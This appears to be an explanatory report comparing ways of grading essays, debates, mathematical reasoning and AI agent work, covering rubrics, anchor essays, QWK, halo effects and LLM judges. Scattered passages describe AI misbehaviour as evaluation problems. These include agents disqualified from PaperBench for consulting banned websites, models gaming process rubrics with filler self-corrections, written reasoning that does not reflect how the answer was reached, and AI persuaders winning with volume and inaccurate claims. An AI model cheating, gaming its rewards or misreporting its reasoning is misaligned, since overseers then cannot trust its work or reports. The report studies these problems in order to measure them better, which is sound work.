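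In the online votes, the winner on argument predicted the overall winner with an error of 23.9, compared with 41.0 for sources and 47.2 for language. But DebateArt calculates the overall winner from the votes on each dimension, and argument has 3 of the 7 points, so some of the match between argument and the overall result is automatic. Voters also called about two thirds of the debates a tie on sources and on language, so the votes on argument decided most of them.

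*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Debatrix, this time using GPT-4o mini, with three experienced judges on 200 debates in Chinese. Debatrix agreed with the judges 56% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 73% of the time, with ties counted as agreement. Debatrix's agreement rose to 66% when debates with human debaters were left out.

In 30 debates between people and AI systems, the human debaters averaged 1.22 points out of 3 from the human judges but only 0.42 from Debatrix. The researchers think Debatrix's criteria disadvantaged people who spoke aloud. Speakers rarely cite references in full, which lowers their score for sources, and verbal habits and transcription errors make their language look worse. The human judges cared more about logic and debating skill.

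### Quality and persuasion

Since debaters are trying to persuade, an alternative to a rubric is to measure how much they change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

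Debating skill seemed to help. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. But members of the public who had done well in an online persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2, and AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive largely because they wrote more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims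 that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

A persuasive speech can deserve a low score. Suppose a speaker for abolishing exams makes a dozen claims, explains none of them, and never answers the point about fairness. The number of reasons may impress the audience, but a WSDC judge would lower the content score for weak explanation and the strategy score for missing a central issue. WUDC rules give no credit for the number of arguments in itself, and judges can't reward irrational rhetoric on the grounds that it would have persuaded a voter.

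The chats don't show how often this happens in real debates. The persuaders had no opponent, but in a debate the other team can expose a false or empty claim. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also come from written conversations, and a speech to an audience may work differently.

Which standard to use depends on what the grader wants to know. Teachers and tournament judges should use a debate rubric, because it rewards learnable skills and can be fair to a team that has to defend an unpopular side. Opinion change depends partly on the audience. In the experiments, the AI systems' advantage over people was 8.7 points among participants who were initially fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly supportive, perhaps because the second group had less room to become more supportive.

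Someone who wants to know whether a campaign works, or how dangerous an AI system's persuasive abilities are, should measure opinions or behaviour directly. In another of the experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Measuring again later is also worthwhile, because the effects can fade. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

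Neither standard is enough for someone using a debate to decide what to believe, because they also need to know whether the claims are true. LLM judges may not be able to tell them. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading models judged debate replies that drew on retrieved evidence. The models agreed strongly with one another, but their agreement was most misleading on "Quality", the criterion that covers factual support. The paper suggests that the judges agreed on what sounded plausible, partly because the criterion combined factual accuracy, evidence, reasoning and usefulness in one score. It would be better to ask separately whether each important claim is true and whether the cited source supports it, and to have the grader check the source.

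## How well do rubrics measure the quality of essays?

An essay, like a debate speech, can argue either side of a question, so a single reference answer isn't enough to grade it. Essays are easier to score with a rubric than debates or counselling sessions because the writer has no opponent to answer and the grader can reread the whole text. Testing organisations have scored essays with rubrics for decades.

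Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, used 1,783 essays in which 13-year-olds argued about how computers affect people. Human raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6 on five traits, and the researchers grouped the six scores into three levels. Descriptions of those levels might look like this:

| Trait | Weak (1–2) | Fair (3–4) | Strong (5–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
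| Ideas and content | States an opinion with little support | Gives reasons but develops them unevenly | Develops clear ideas and supports them well |
| Organisation | Puts ideas in no clear order | Has a clear order but abrupt links | Builds each paragraph on the one before |
| Word choice | Often uses vague or wrong words | Uses plain words that make sense | Uses precise words that suit the reader |
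| Sentence fluency | Is awkward to read aloud | Is readable but repetitive | Varies its sentences and flows well |
| Conventions | Has errors that obscure the meaning | Has noticeable errors but is clear | Has few errors |

Two careful raters could still disagree about how many errors are "noticeable", so rater training usually includes anchor essays, which are real essays that experienced raters have already scored. New raters score some of them, compare their scores with the agreed ones and discuss the differences. For example, *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) reports that raters for BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan, attend workshops with real test responses before they start.

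A rater uses anchors to decide where a new essay belongs on the scale, not as answers the essay has to match. If the anchor for a 5 argues that computers isolate people, an essay about how computers keep families in touch can also earn a 5, even though the two share no arguments. The anchor for a 2 is a bad essay, so no one would use it as a reference answer.

### How far trained raters agree

Trained raters don't always agree when they score essays. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed 631 short German responses by university students, each scored by two to five trained raters. The economics students had 150 to 250 words for tasks such as arguing for and against personalised "nudges" to save energy. Agreement between raters reached an alpha of about 0.67 or more, which the researchers call tentatively acceptable, on only five of the 31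 economics measures. Three of those five only checked whether the student had made a serious attempt, and the other two were total scores.

Raters usually agreed more on the total than on individual criteria. Across the four economics tasks, alpha was 0.30 to 0.64 for coherence and 0.58 to 0.71 for the total. Suppose one rater thinks an essay is coherent but has no conclusion, and another thinks it has a conclusion but is incoherent. If they agree on everything else and the two criteria carry equal weight, they will give the same total. That is good enough for a grade, but the two raters would give the student opposite advice.

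A rater can also give different traits scores that are too similar. In a halo effect, the rater's overall impression of an essay influences the score for every trait, so a persuasive essay gets a higher mark for spelling than it deserves. This is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so trait scores should correlate to some extent even without a halo effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated halo by adjusting for essay quality and rater strictness, then checking whether the remaining differences in trait scores still moved together. When LLM judges and people scored the same kind of work on the same scale, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. LLM judges had seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people in an initial comparison, but it used different essays and scales for the two groups.

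Asking the judge about each trait in a separate request halved the halo effect. Human raters could similarly mark every essay for organisation before starting on word choice. If they don't, five trait scores may contain little more information than one overall score.

### How far language models agree with people

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement between models and people, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. The review didn't calculate an average because the studies were too different.

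Some of the spread comes from the essays, which ranged from primary-school writing to university work in seven languages. The models and prompts also varied. One study alone found QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and collection of essays. Some papers reported only their best result, while others gave an average or the full range. A low QWK may also be due to inconsistent human raters, since a model can't agree closely with scores that are partly random.

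Li and colleagues noticed higher agreement when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays, but they didn't test this systematically. Agreement also tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays. Models may have seen these essays in training, although Sunkavalli looked for signs of this in two public collections and found none. The review also mostly covers old models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while only five used Claude and three used Gemini.

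Newer models can still differ greatly in strictness. Sunkavalli had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The rubric gives up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a total of 1,000. The models' scores all correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models were on average 219 points apart on the same essays, which is more than the maximum score for a skill.

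On English essays from the ASAP collection, two trained people differed in strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven models will naturally have a wider range than two people, but after allowing for this, the models' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

Replacing a model with a newer version can change the scores too. One update shifted ENEM scores by 133 points, so a school that switched models between two exams might have thought its students had got worse. Averaging several scores for each essay wouldn't have corrected this. Comparing the model's scores with human scores for 30 to 100 essays, and adjusting for the difference, removed most of the error that could be corrected. The human-scored essays serve the same purpose as anchors for a new rater. A grader who only needs a ranking can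 avoid the problem by comparing essays side by side.

### Overall scores and trait scores

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by US school students, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, each scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, each scored from 1 to 5 on three traits.

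Llama 3.1 70B agreed most closely with human raters on all three datasets. Its QWK was 0.60 for the overall scores in ASAP 2.0, but its average for the traits was at most 0.32 in ELLIPSE and 0.41 in DREsS. The essays, writers and human raters also differed between datasets, so this doesn't prove that overall scores are easier for a model. A fairer test would have people and models give both kinds of score to the same essays.

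The results for individual traits look as if the model can judge how an essay hangs together but not its grammar. However, much of the difference is due to strictness. QWK can be written as:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the scores ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

For grammar, the two averages are about 1.47 and 1.85, so QWK is 1 − 1.47/1.85, or 0.20. The model's grammar scores averaged 1.04 points below the human ones, which adds 1.04² = 1.08 to both numbers. Raising all the model's scores by 1.04 points would remove that 1.08 and bring QWK to about 1 − 0.39/0.77 = 0.49. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for every trait. The estimates are rough because they use rounded figures and ignore the limits of the scale.

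| Trait | QWK | Model's average score minus people's | QWK if the averages matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ELLIPSE** | | | |
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| **DREsS** | | | |
| Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| Organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
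| Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

After correcting for the model's strictness, its agreement with human raters is nearly as high on grammar and conventions as on cohesion, and in DREsS the model does better on language than on content or organisation. So the model seems to have ranked the essays' grammar fairly well but expected much more of the writers than the human raters did. Kucia and colleagues suggest that it may have held learners to the standard of native speakers because the prompt didn't mention who the writers were. The model's disagreement with the raters about content is harder to fix, because its average content scores were already close to theirs.

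These figures come from a prompt that gave only the trait names and the scale. Adding full level descriptions made the model's grammar scores only slightly less harsh (0.95 points too low) and its cohesion scores much harsher (0.55 points too low). The descriptions evidently didn't calibrate the model's strictness. In ELLIPSE, though, five human-scored essays were usually enough to detect the bias.

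Human scores are also an imperfect standard. In ASAP 2.0, they had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, compared with 0.47 for the model's scores. Longer essays may be better, since a student with more to say can develop more ideas. But if the raters partly rewarded length itself, a model that didn't would agree with them less even though its scores were more accurate.

Favero and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 agreed with human raters more on ideas and content (QWK 0.45) than on conventions (0.29). A much smaller model they trained on 1,069 human-scored essays did better on every trait, including ideas and content (0.59) and conventions (0.48). It had probably learned how these raters used the scale, which a written rubric conveys poorly.

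### Does each criterion affect the score separately?

A model may give five trait scores without making five separate judgements. Huang, Wang and Hsieh looked for evidence of this inside 25 small language models. They took 26 good BESTEP responses and had another model make each one worse on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. They compared the original and worsened versions using the scoring models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. For each criterion, the average difference gave them a "direction" that they could add to the activations to see how the score changed.

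For the two longer writing tasks, the criteria had partly separate directions. But on average across all criteria, adding the direction that matched an essay's weakness raised its score by only 0.007 points more than adding the direction for a different criterion. That advantage was under 2% of the total effect. The result was about the same for the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

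One explanation is that the models have a single sense of quality, much like a human rater with a strong halo effect. However, the researchers measured only the overall score. When a rubric adds up its criteria, better vocabulary raises the total even if grammar was the problem, so a model with a separate sense of each trait could produce a similar result. The original essays were already good, which should have limited how much the other criteria could raise the total, but the evidence for a single sense of quality is still indirect. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions, unlike those normally used for grading. A more direct test would be to lower the quality of one trait and check whether only that trait's score changes.

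### Can a model replace one of the raters?

Baumartz and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one rater in a group of human raters. They combined 15 open-weight models with many prompts, replaced one person's scores with the model's, and recalculated agreement (alpha). For 91 of 103 measures, at least one combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement.

This is a best case, since only 14.6% of the replacements maintained or raised agreement, and the best combination varied by task and criterion. The researchers tried about 50 combinations on each task. With three raters to replace, that gave about 150 chances of success on each criterion, so some of the successes may be luck. A school would need to choose its model on one set of essays and test it on another.

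It is also easier for a model to match a group of raters who barely agree with each other. When the human raters judged whether an essay on nudging reached a clear conclusion, their alpha was 0.04, so almost any replacement for one of them could agree with the rest as well as that rater did. If a model replaces the one rater who was right, agreement may rise while the scores get worse.

### Short answers with expected content

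The medical students in the same study had to name diagnoses, tests and treatments, and raters used most of the criteria to check whether a particular item was present. Raters agreed more on the medical measures than on the economics ones. Alpha reached about 0.67 for 32 of the 72 measures in medicine and 5 of the 31 in economics.

A rubric for short factual answers can work much like a reference answer. For the question "Which two planets have no moons?", a rubric that gives one point for Mercury and one for Venus contains the same information as the reference "Mercury and Venus", plus a rule for partial credit. An essay rubric can't list the expected content this way, because the writer chooses the argument.

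Such questions are often not easy to score automatically. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 QWK values from eight studies of the same ten short-answer questions in science and reading. Models agreed with people less on the reading questions than on the science ones. How well people agreed with each other on a question didn't predict how well models would agree with them, although ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

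In the clearest example, students had to name one trait of Rose, a character in a story, based on her conversations, and support it with a detail. The rubric gives one point for the trait and another for the detail, but no points without an acceptable trait. Human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.97. The best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50.

The models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling and an action, not a lasting trait. The rubric doesn't list the acceptable traits, so the grader has to understand what a trait is. Under the rule about credit, a student who writes "frustrated" and adds a good supporting detail should get 0, but a model that accepts the word gives 2, the largest error possible on this question.

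Hardy also found that GPT-style models did worse than older kinds such as BERT, and attributes this to GPT-style models being trained to predict the next word. But researchers had trained nearly all the older models on human-scored answers to these questions, while most of the GPT-style results came from prompting alone. Hardy tries to adjust for this, but the effect of the model type is hard to separate from the effect of training on scored answers. Children's misspellings may be another obstacle, since a teacher can often work out one that a model hasn't seen before.

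The published results may even be too optimistic. Most studies that used these questions left some out or didn't report QWK, and Hardy suspects that researchers were hiding poor results. But the newest OpenAI model in the analysis is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, and current models may understand the question about Rose much better. In Hardy's informal tests, more detailed instructions and the full story hardly helped. A teacher who wants to use a newer model could first give it a few answers like "frustrated" and check whether it awards any points.

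## What does grading the process show that grading the result misses?

An essay marker usually sees only the finished essay, but a maths teacher often asks to see the working too. Whether to grade the result or the process is a separate choice from whether to use a reference answer or a rubric, so there are four combinations:

| | Reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | An answer key for a maths test | Criteria for a finished research report |
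| **Process** | A worked solution to compare with the pupil's working | Criteria for the steps |

Grading the process doesn't always require a rubric. If there is only one sensible way to solve a problem, a teacher can just compare the pupil's working with a worked solution. If there are several, the teacher needs a rubric that describes what any good method has to do. The scales for rating whole counselling sessions are rubrics of this kind.

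### One fraction, graded four ways

Suppose three pupils simplify 16/64. Ana crosses out the 6 in both numbers and gets 1/4. Ben halves the top and bottom four times and also gets 1/4. Cara divides both by 16 but thinks 64 ÷ 16 is 5, so she gets 1/5. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Ana's mistake as an example of a right answer from faulty reasoning.

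| Method | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key: "1/4" | right | right | wrong |
| Rubric for the result: equals 16/64; is in lowest terms | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Worked solution: "16 ÷ 16 = 1; 64 ÷ 16 = 4" | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Rubric for the steps: divides top and bottom by the same number; gets the divisions right | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both ways of grading the result give Ana full marks, although her method would also wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4. Both ways of grading the process catch her mistake. But grading against the worked solution also gives Ben no marks, which puts him below Cara, who got the wrong answer. A sensible teacher would accept Ben's halving, but only by relying on a general idea of what makes a step valid, which is an unwritten rubric.

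### How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

How often a right answer comes with a faulty solution depends on the model, the problems and what counts as a fault. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) gave eight models 50 problems each. They got 211 answers right, and 21 of those (10%) came with a faulty solution. The paper reports 5% because it divides by all 400 answers. The best model, o3-mini, had 2 faulty solutions among 42 right answers. The reverse, a wrong answer caused by a slip in an otherwise sound solution, occurred only six times.

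*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its "thinking" mode turned off. Of 388 solutions with the right answer, 194 (50%) contained at least one wrong step. An LLM judged the steps, and a solution counted as faulty even if the wrong step didn't affect the answer. Only 18% of the steps in these solutions were wrong. Grading only the result also hides good work, since about half of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right.

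Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly at least once, but only with faulty reasoning. GPT-5 reasoned badly in 4 of its 29 right answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 (30%), Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini in 12 of 25 (48%). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, since these were likely to expose the problem. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would likely make fewer such mistakes on the same problems.

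The faults differ in seriousness. Mang and colleagues sorted those of the smaller model, a version of Qwen3-4B trained only to get answers right, into six types:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
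| "Miracle step" | Writes the right value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

A teacher might forgive the harmless error, but a miracle step contains nothing to credit. The flaws in a model's reasoning also vary with the kind of problem. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad problems, found that models relied more on trial and error and on a few test cases when a problem had a final answer. They more often invented facts on problems without one, such as proofs.

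Faulty reasoning also affects training. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model which learns from its own right answers may be learning bad reasoning along with them. Mang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to get right answers and another to score well on a process rubric. They then gave each copy 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students:

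| Problems solved at least once | Trained on answers | Trained with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The first row means little by itself. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The second row is better evidence that the rubric helped, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and it had also written the rubrics and assigned the scores used in training. A manual check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. The researchers still can't tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics.

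### Marking each step

Researchers graded steps before they wrote rubrics for them. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper on mathematics, as an early example. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model learns to score each step for correctness, and that multiplying these scores can give a score for the whole solution. Xie and colleagues object that such models need huge numbers of human labels and give no reason for their scores.

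A rubric written for the particular problem can show the grader what to look for. Mang and colleagues compared three ways of spotting right answers with faulty reasoning, using F1, a measure that combines the share of faulty solutions caught with the share of flagged solutions that were faulty. An existing step-scoring model scored 0.38, a small language model given descriptions of the six faults scored 0.55, and a model trained to apply problem-specific rubrics scored 0.69. Even with that last model, 17.6% of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 had faulty reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those it gave 0.

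Xie and colleagues go further and attach each criterion to a step. Their rubrics contain expected steps, mistakes to avoid, and optional clever ideas. GPT-5 wrote them after comparing its own right and wrong solutions to the same problem. One problem states that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric expects the solver to:

- multiply the two equations, which gives 12 on the right
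- expand the left side to xy + 2 + 1/(xy)
- subtract 2 to get 10

The mistake to avoid is forgetting the 2, and the clever idea is getting the answer without working out x or y.

An LLM judge decides whether the solution meets each criterion and which step the criterion applies to. In this example, the three expected steps are worth 0.8 points in total, the mistake subtracts 1 point and the clever idea adds 1. Each step gets its own points, which the program compares with the points for the same step in other attempts at the problem. A good step can therefore earn a reward even if the final answer is wrong. The right answer earns a separate reward.

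To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 664 criteria from 100 solutions. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. When the judge and the researchers both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time, so roughly one in five of these criteria may reward or penalise the wrong step. The step scores were still accurate enough to improve training. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests after training with them, compared with 69.0% after training with one rubric score for the whole solution.

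A process rubric can also teach a model to imitate the signs of careful work. Before training, Qwen3-8B used an average of 0.9 self-correcting phrases per solution to AIME problems. Training with a single rubric score raised the average to 25.4, and many solutions repeated themselves. Scoring each step reduced it to 14.8, still far above the original 0.9.

### Credit for partial progress

Some tasks are so long that a grader who looks only at the result would give nearly everyone zero. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, models that can write and run code on their own, can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, each written with help from one of the paper's original authors, break this work into 8,316 yes-or-no items. The items check whether the code is right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. They form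 a tree in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

Suppose an agent writes correct code for an experiment (weight 1) and runs it (weight 1), but the results don't match (weight 2). The experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If this experiment has a weight of 3 within the paper, and the agent never started a second experiment with a weight of 2, the total is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.3. A grader who checked only the results would give 0. Partial credit mattered because even the best agent the researchers tested in April 2025 averaged only 21.0%.

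Grading the steps doesn't replace grading the result, however. A cheaper version of PaperBench checks only whether the code looks right, and the scores OpenAI's o1 got on it correlated weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full test. The full test also reruns the code on a clean machine, so an agent can't earn credit by typing in the expected numbers. A program also searched the agents' logs for banned websites, such as those with the papers' original code, which led the researchers to disqualify 10 of 646 runs. Some of those runs might have looked fine from the finished work alone.

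A human expert takes tens of hours to grade a submission. An LLM judge, o3-mini, graded one for about $66, with an F1 of 0.83 against expert verdicts.

Conversations can make partial progress too, but they can also go backwards. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots on how they move a simulated user towards feeling understood, accepted and able to act. Before the conversation, an LLM judge estimates how much help the user needs on each of these three dimensions. During the conversation, it regularly rates progress and harm separately. Progress on a dimension adds 1 or 3 points, while harm subtracts 2 points, or 4 to 5 if it is severe. Points count for more on the dimensions where the user needs more help.

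Suppose the student who can't sleep before exams starts with needs of 10 for understanding, 20 for acceptance and 20 for feeling able to act. The overall size of the need is √(10² + 20² + 20²) = 30, and the formula becomes:

progress = (10 × understanding + 20 × acceptance + 20 × ability to act) ÷ 30

A reply that gives the student a new insight into the problem earns 3 points for understanding, so progress is 30/30 = 1. A reply that recognises a fear the student hasn't mentioned earns 3 points for acceptance, so progress is 60/30 = 2. A reply that clarifies the problem but lectures the student earns 1 point for understanding but loses 2 for ability to act, so progress is (10 − 40)/30 = −1. The student's needs then change, and the next reply is scored against the new ones.

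The final score combines the outcome with how efficiently and steadily the chatbot reached it. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both averaged about 104 for outcome, but Seed scored 60 for efficiency while Gemini scored 104. Zhang and colleagues explain that Seed kept soothing users without moving the conversation forward.

To test the method, the researchers kept 251 replies the same but changed what the user needed. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, as it should have. When they replaced 98 replies with flattery, slogans or psychological jargon, it fell in 81.6%. A plain weighted sum of the same ratings fell much less often when the user's needs changed (46.2%) but slightly more often for the replaced replies (85.9%), so the more complicated formula mainly helps to fit the score to the user's needs.

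EMPA's scores are consistent with its theory of empathy, but nobody has yet validated them against whether actual users feel helped. In a small pilot, human raters imagined themselves as the user and judged the replies, but they disagreed too much for the researchers to treat their ratings as ground truth.

### Finding the evidence in a long record

A process rubric is only useful if the grader can find the relevant steps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test that measures this. It has 2,458 yes-or-no verdicts, 1,615 on finished research reports and 843 on logs of coding agents. The logs average about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), seven times as many as the reports.

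In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent rightly refuses, but it explains that a hidden rule forbids sharing the key, which violates its instruction not to mention the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoided revealing its instructions. An LLM judge answered yes because the agent had refused, confusing a good outcome with following the rules along the way.

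Of 18 judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding logs (89.4%). Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final agreed verdicts. So the best models were about as accurate as people, and both were less accurate on logs than on reports. But the test excluded subjective and ambiguous criteria, and judges would probably do worse on something like empathy. Even a small error rate can also produce many wrong verdicts when a rubric has hundreds of items.

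Judges mostly made mistakes by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 21% on coding logs, so a second model could catch some of the first one's errors. Asking the same model several times also helped, but most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. Checking four or five criteria in one request saved money but made every tested judge less accurate on coding logs, often by 10 points or more.

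### Valid methods that the rubric doesn't expect

A process rubric can penalize someone for solving a problem in an unusual way. In the problem about x and y, a pupil could solve the equations for y first. This leads to xy = 5 + 2√6 or xy = 5 − 2√6, and either value gives xy + 1/(xy) = 10. The method is slower but valid. However, it includes none of the rubric's three expected steps, so a judge who followed the instructions would give it none of the 0.8 points and no bonus.

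It's hard to know how often a rubric penalises a valid alternative solution. In the 100 solutions that Xie and colleagues checked, those with right answers contained 74% of the expected steps. Valid alternative methods may explain some of the missing steps, but so may gaps in the reasoning and mistakes by the judge. The researchers tried to limit the problem by showing GPT-5 several solutions when it wrote each rubric, though they acknowledge that the rubrics may still be biased towards GPT-5's usual methods. They also reward the right answer separately, so an unusual solution that reaches it still earns some credit.

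Mang and colleagues instead told the model that wrote their rubrics to accept any valid method. The criterion "divides top and bottom by the same number" accepts more methods than "divides by 16", but a pupil who correctly writes 16/64 = 2⁴/2⁶ = 2⁻² = 1/4 might still fail it. The criterion "each step follows from the one before" would accept every valid method, but the grader would have to know enough mathematics to check the steps without help. A rubric's author can look for such problems by trying the rubric on several correct solutions that use different methods. If a solution has the right answer but a low process score, someone who knows the subject should read it before it loses marks.

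### Written steps that didn't produce the answer

A model's written steps may not be how it reached its answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by making a model answer problems without any working and looking at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the collection. On AIME problems, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of problems on which it had earlier produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which it had produced other kinds of faulty reasoning.

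The model apparently had some access to the answer before it wrote any steps, and it may have jumped to that answer when its reasoning failed. The researchers suspect that it had memorised some answers from its training data. But a model can include the right answer among 64 candidates without knowing it, and this one may also have used shortcuts to narrow down the possibilities. A model could also remember an answer and then write a correct argument for it, so the same doubt applies to sound solutions.

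How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. If a reader wants a proof, only the written argument matters, however the model came up with it. If a teacher or developer wants to know whether the method will work on the next problem, a new problem is a better test than the written steps. Ana could copy out a perfect explanation of 16/64, but she would still get 12/24 wrong.

An agent's log records its actions as well as its explanations. A grader can rely on the log to show that the agent opened a banned website or never ran the tests, even if the agent describes its reasons inaccurately.

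## How much reliability does a detailed rubric cost?

Each criterion in a rubric is another verdict that the grader can get wrong. A grader that applies 20 criteria will usually make at least one mistake, but the total score may still be more reliable than a single overall verdict, because random errors partly cancel out when many verdicts are averaged.

### Steady totals, unsteady details

Suppose a reply meets all 20 equally weighted criteria of a rubric, and its score is the share of criteria the judge marks as met. If the judge wrongly marks each one unmet 10% of the time, the reply should score 1.0 but will average 0.9. If the errors are independent, about three quarters of gradings will give it 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. The standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for a single verdict and 0.3/√20, or about 0.07, for the average of 20.

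Errors often aren't independent, though. A judge that misreads a reply will probably get several criteria wrong at once. If the errors have a correlation of r with each other, the random error in the average of n verdicts is:

random error = 0.3 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

If the errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.3, the random error for 20 criteria is about 0.17, instead of the 0.07 it would be if they were independent. Adding more criteria hardly helps, because the error can't fall below the error on a single criterion times the square root of the correlation, which is 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16.

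| Criteria | Random error, independent | Random error, correlation 0.3 | Chance that every verdict is right, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.17 | under 0.01% |

The reply deserves 1.0 but gets 0.9 on average, and adding more criteria won't remove this bias. A judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions can be biased too. If it marks 10% of met criteria as unmet and 10% of unmet criteria as met, a reply that meets 18 of the 20 criteria will average 0.82 and one that meets 2 will average 0.18. The judge therefore understates the difference between them as 0.64 instead of 0.80.

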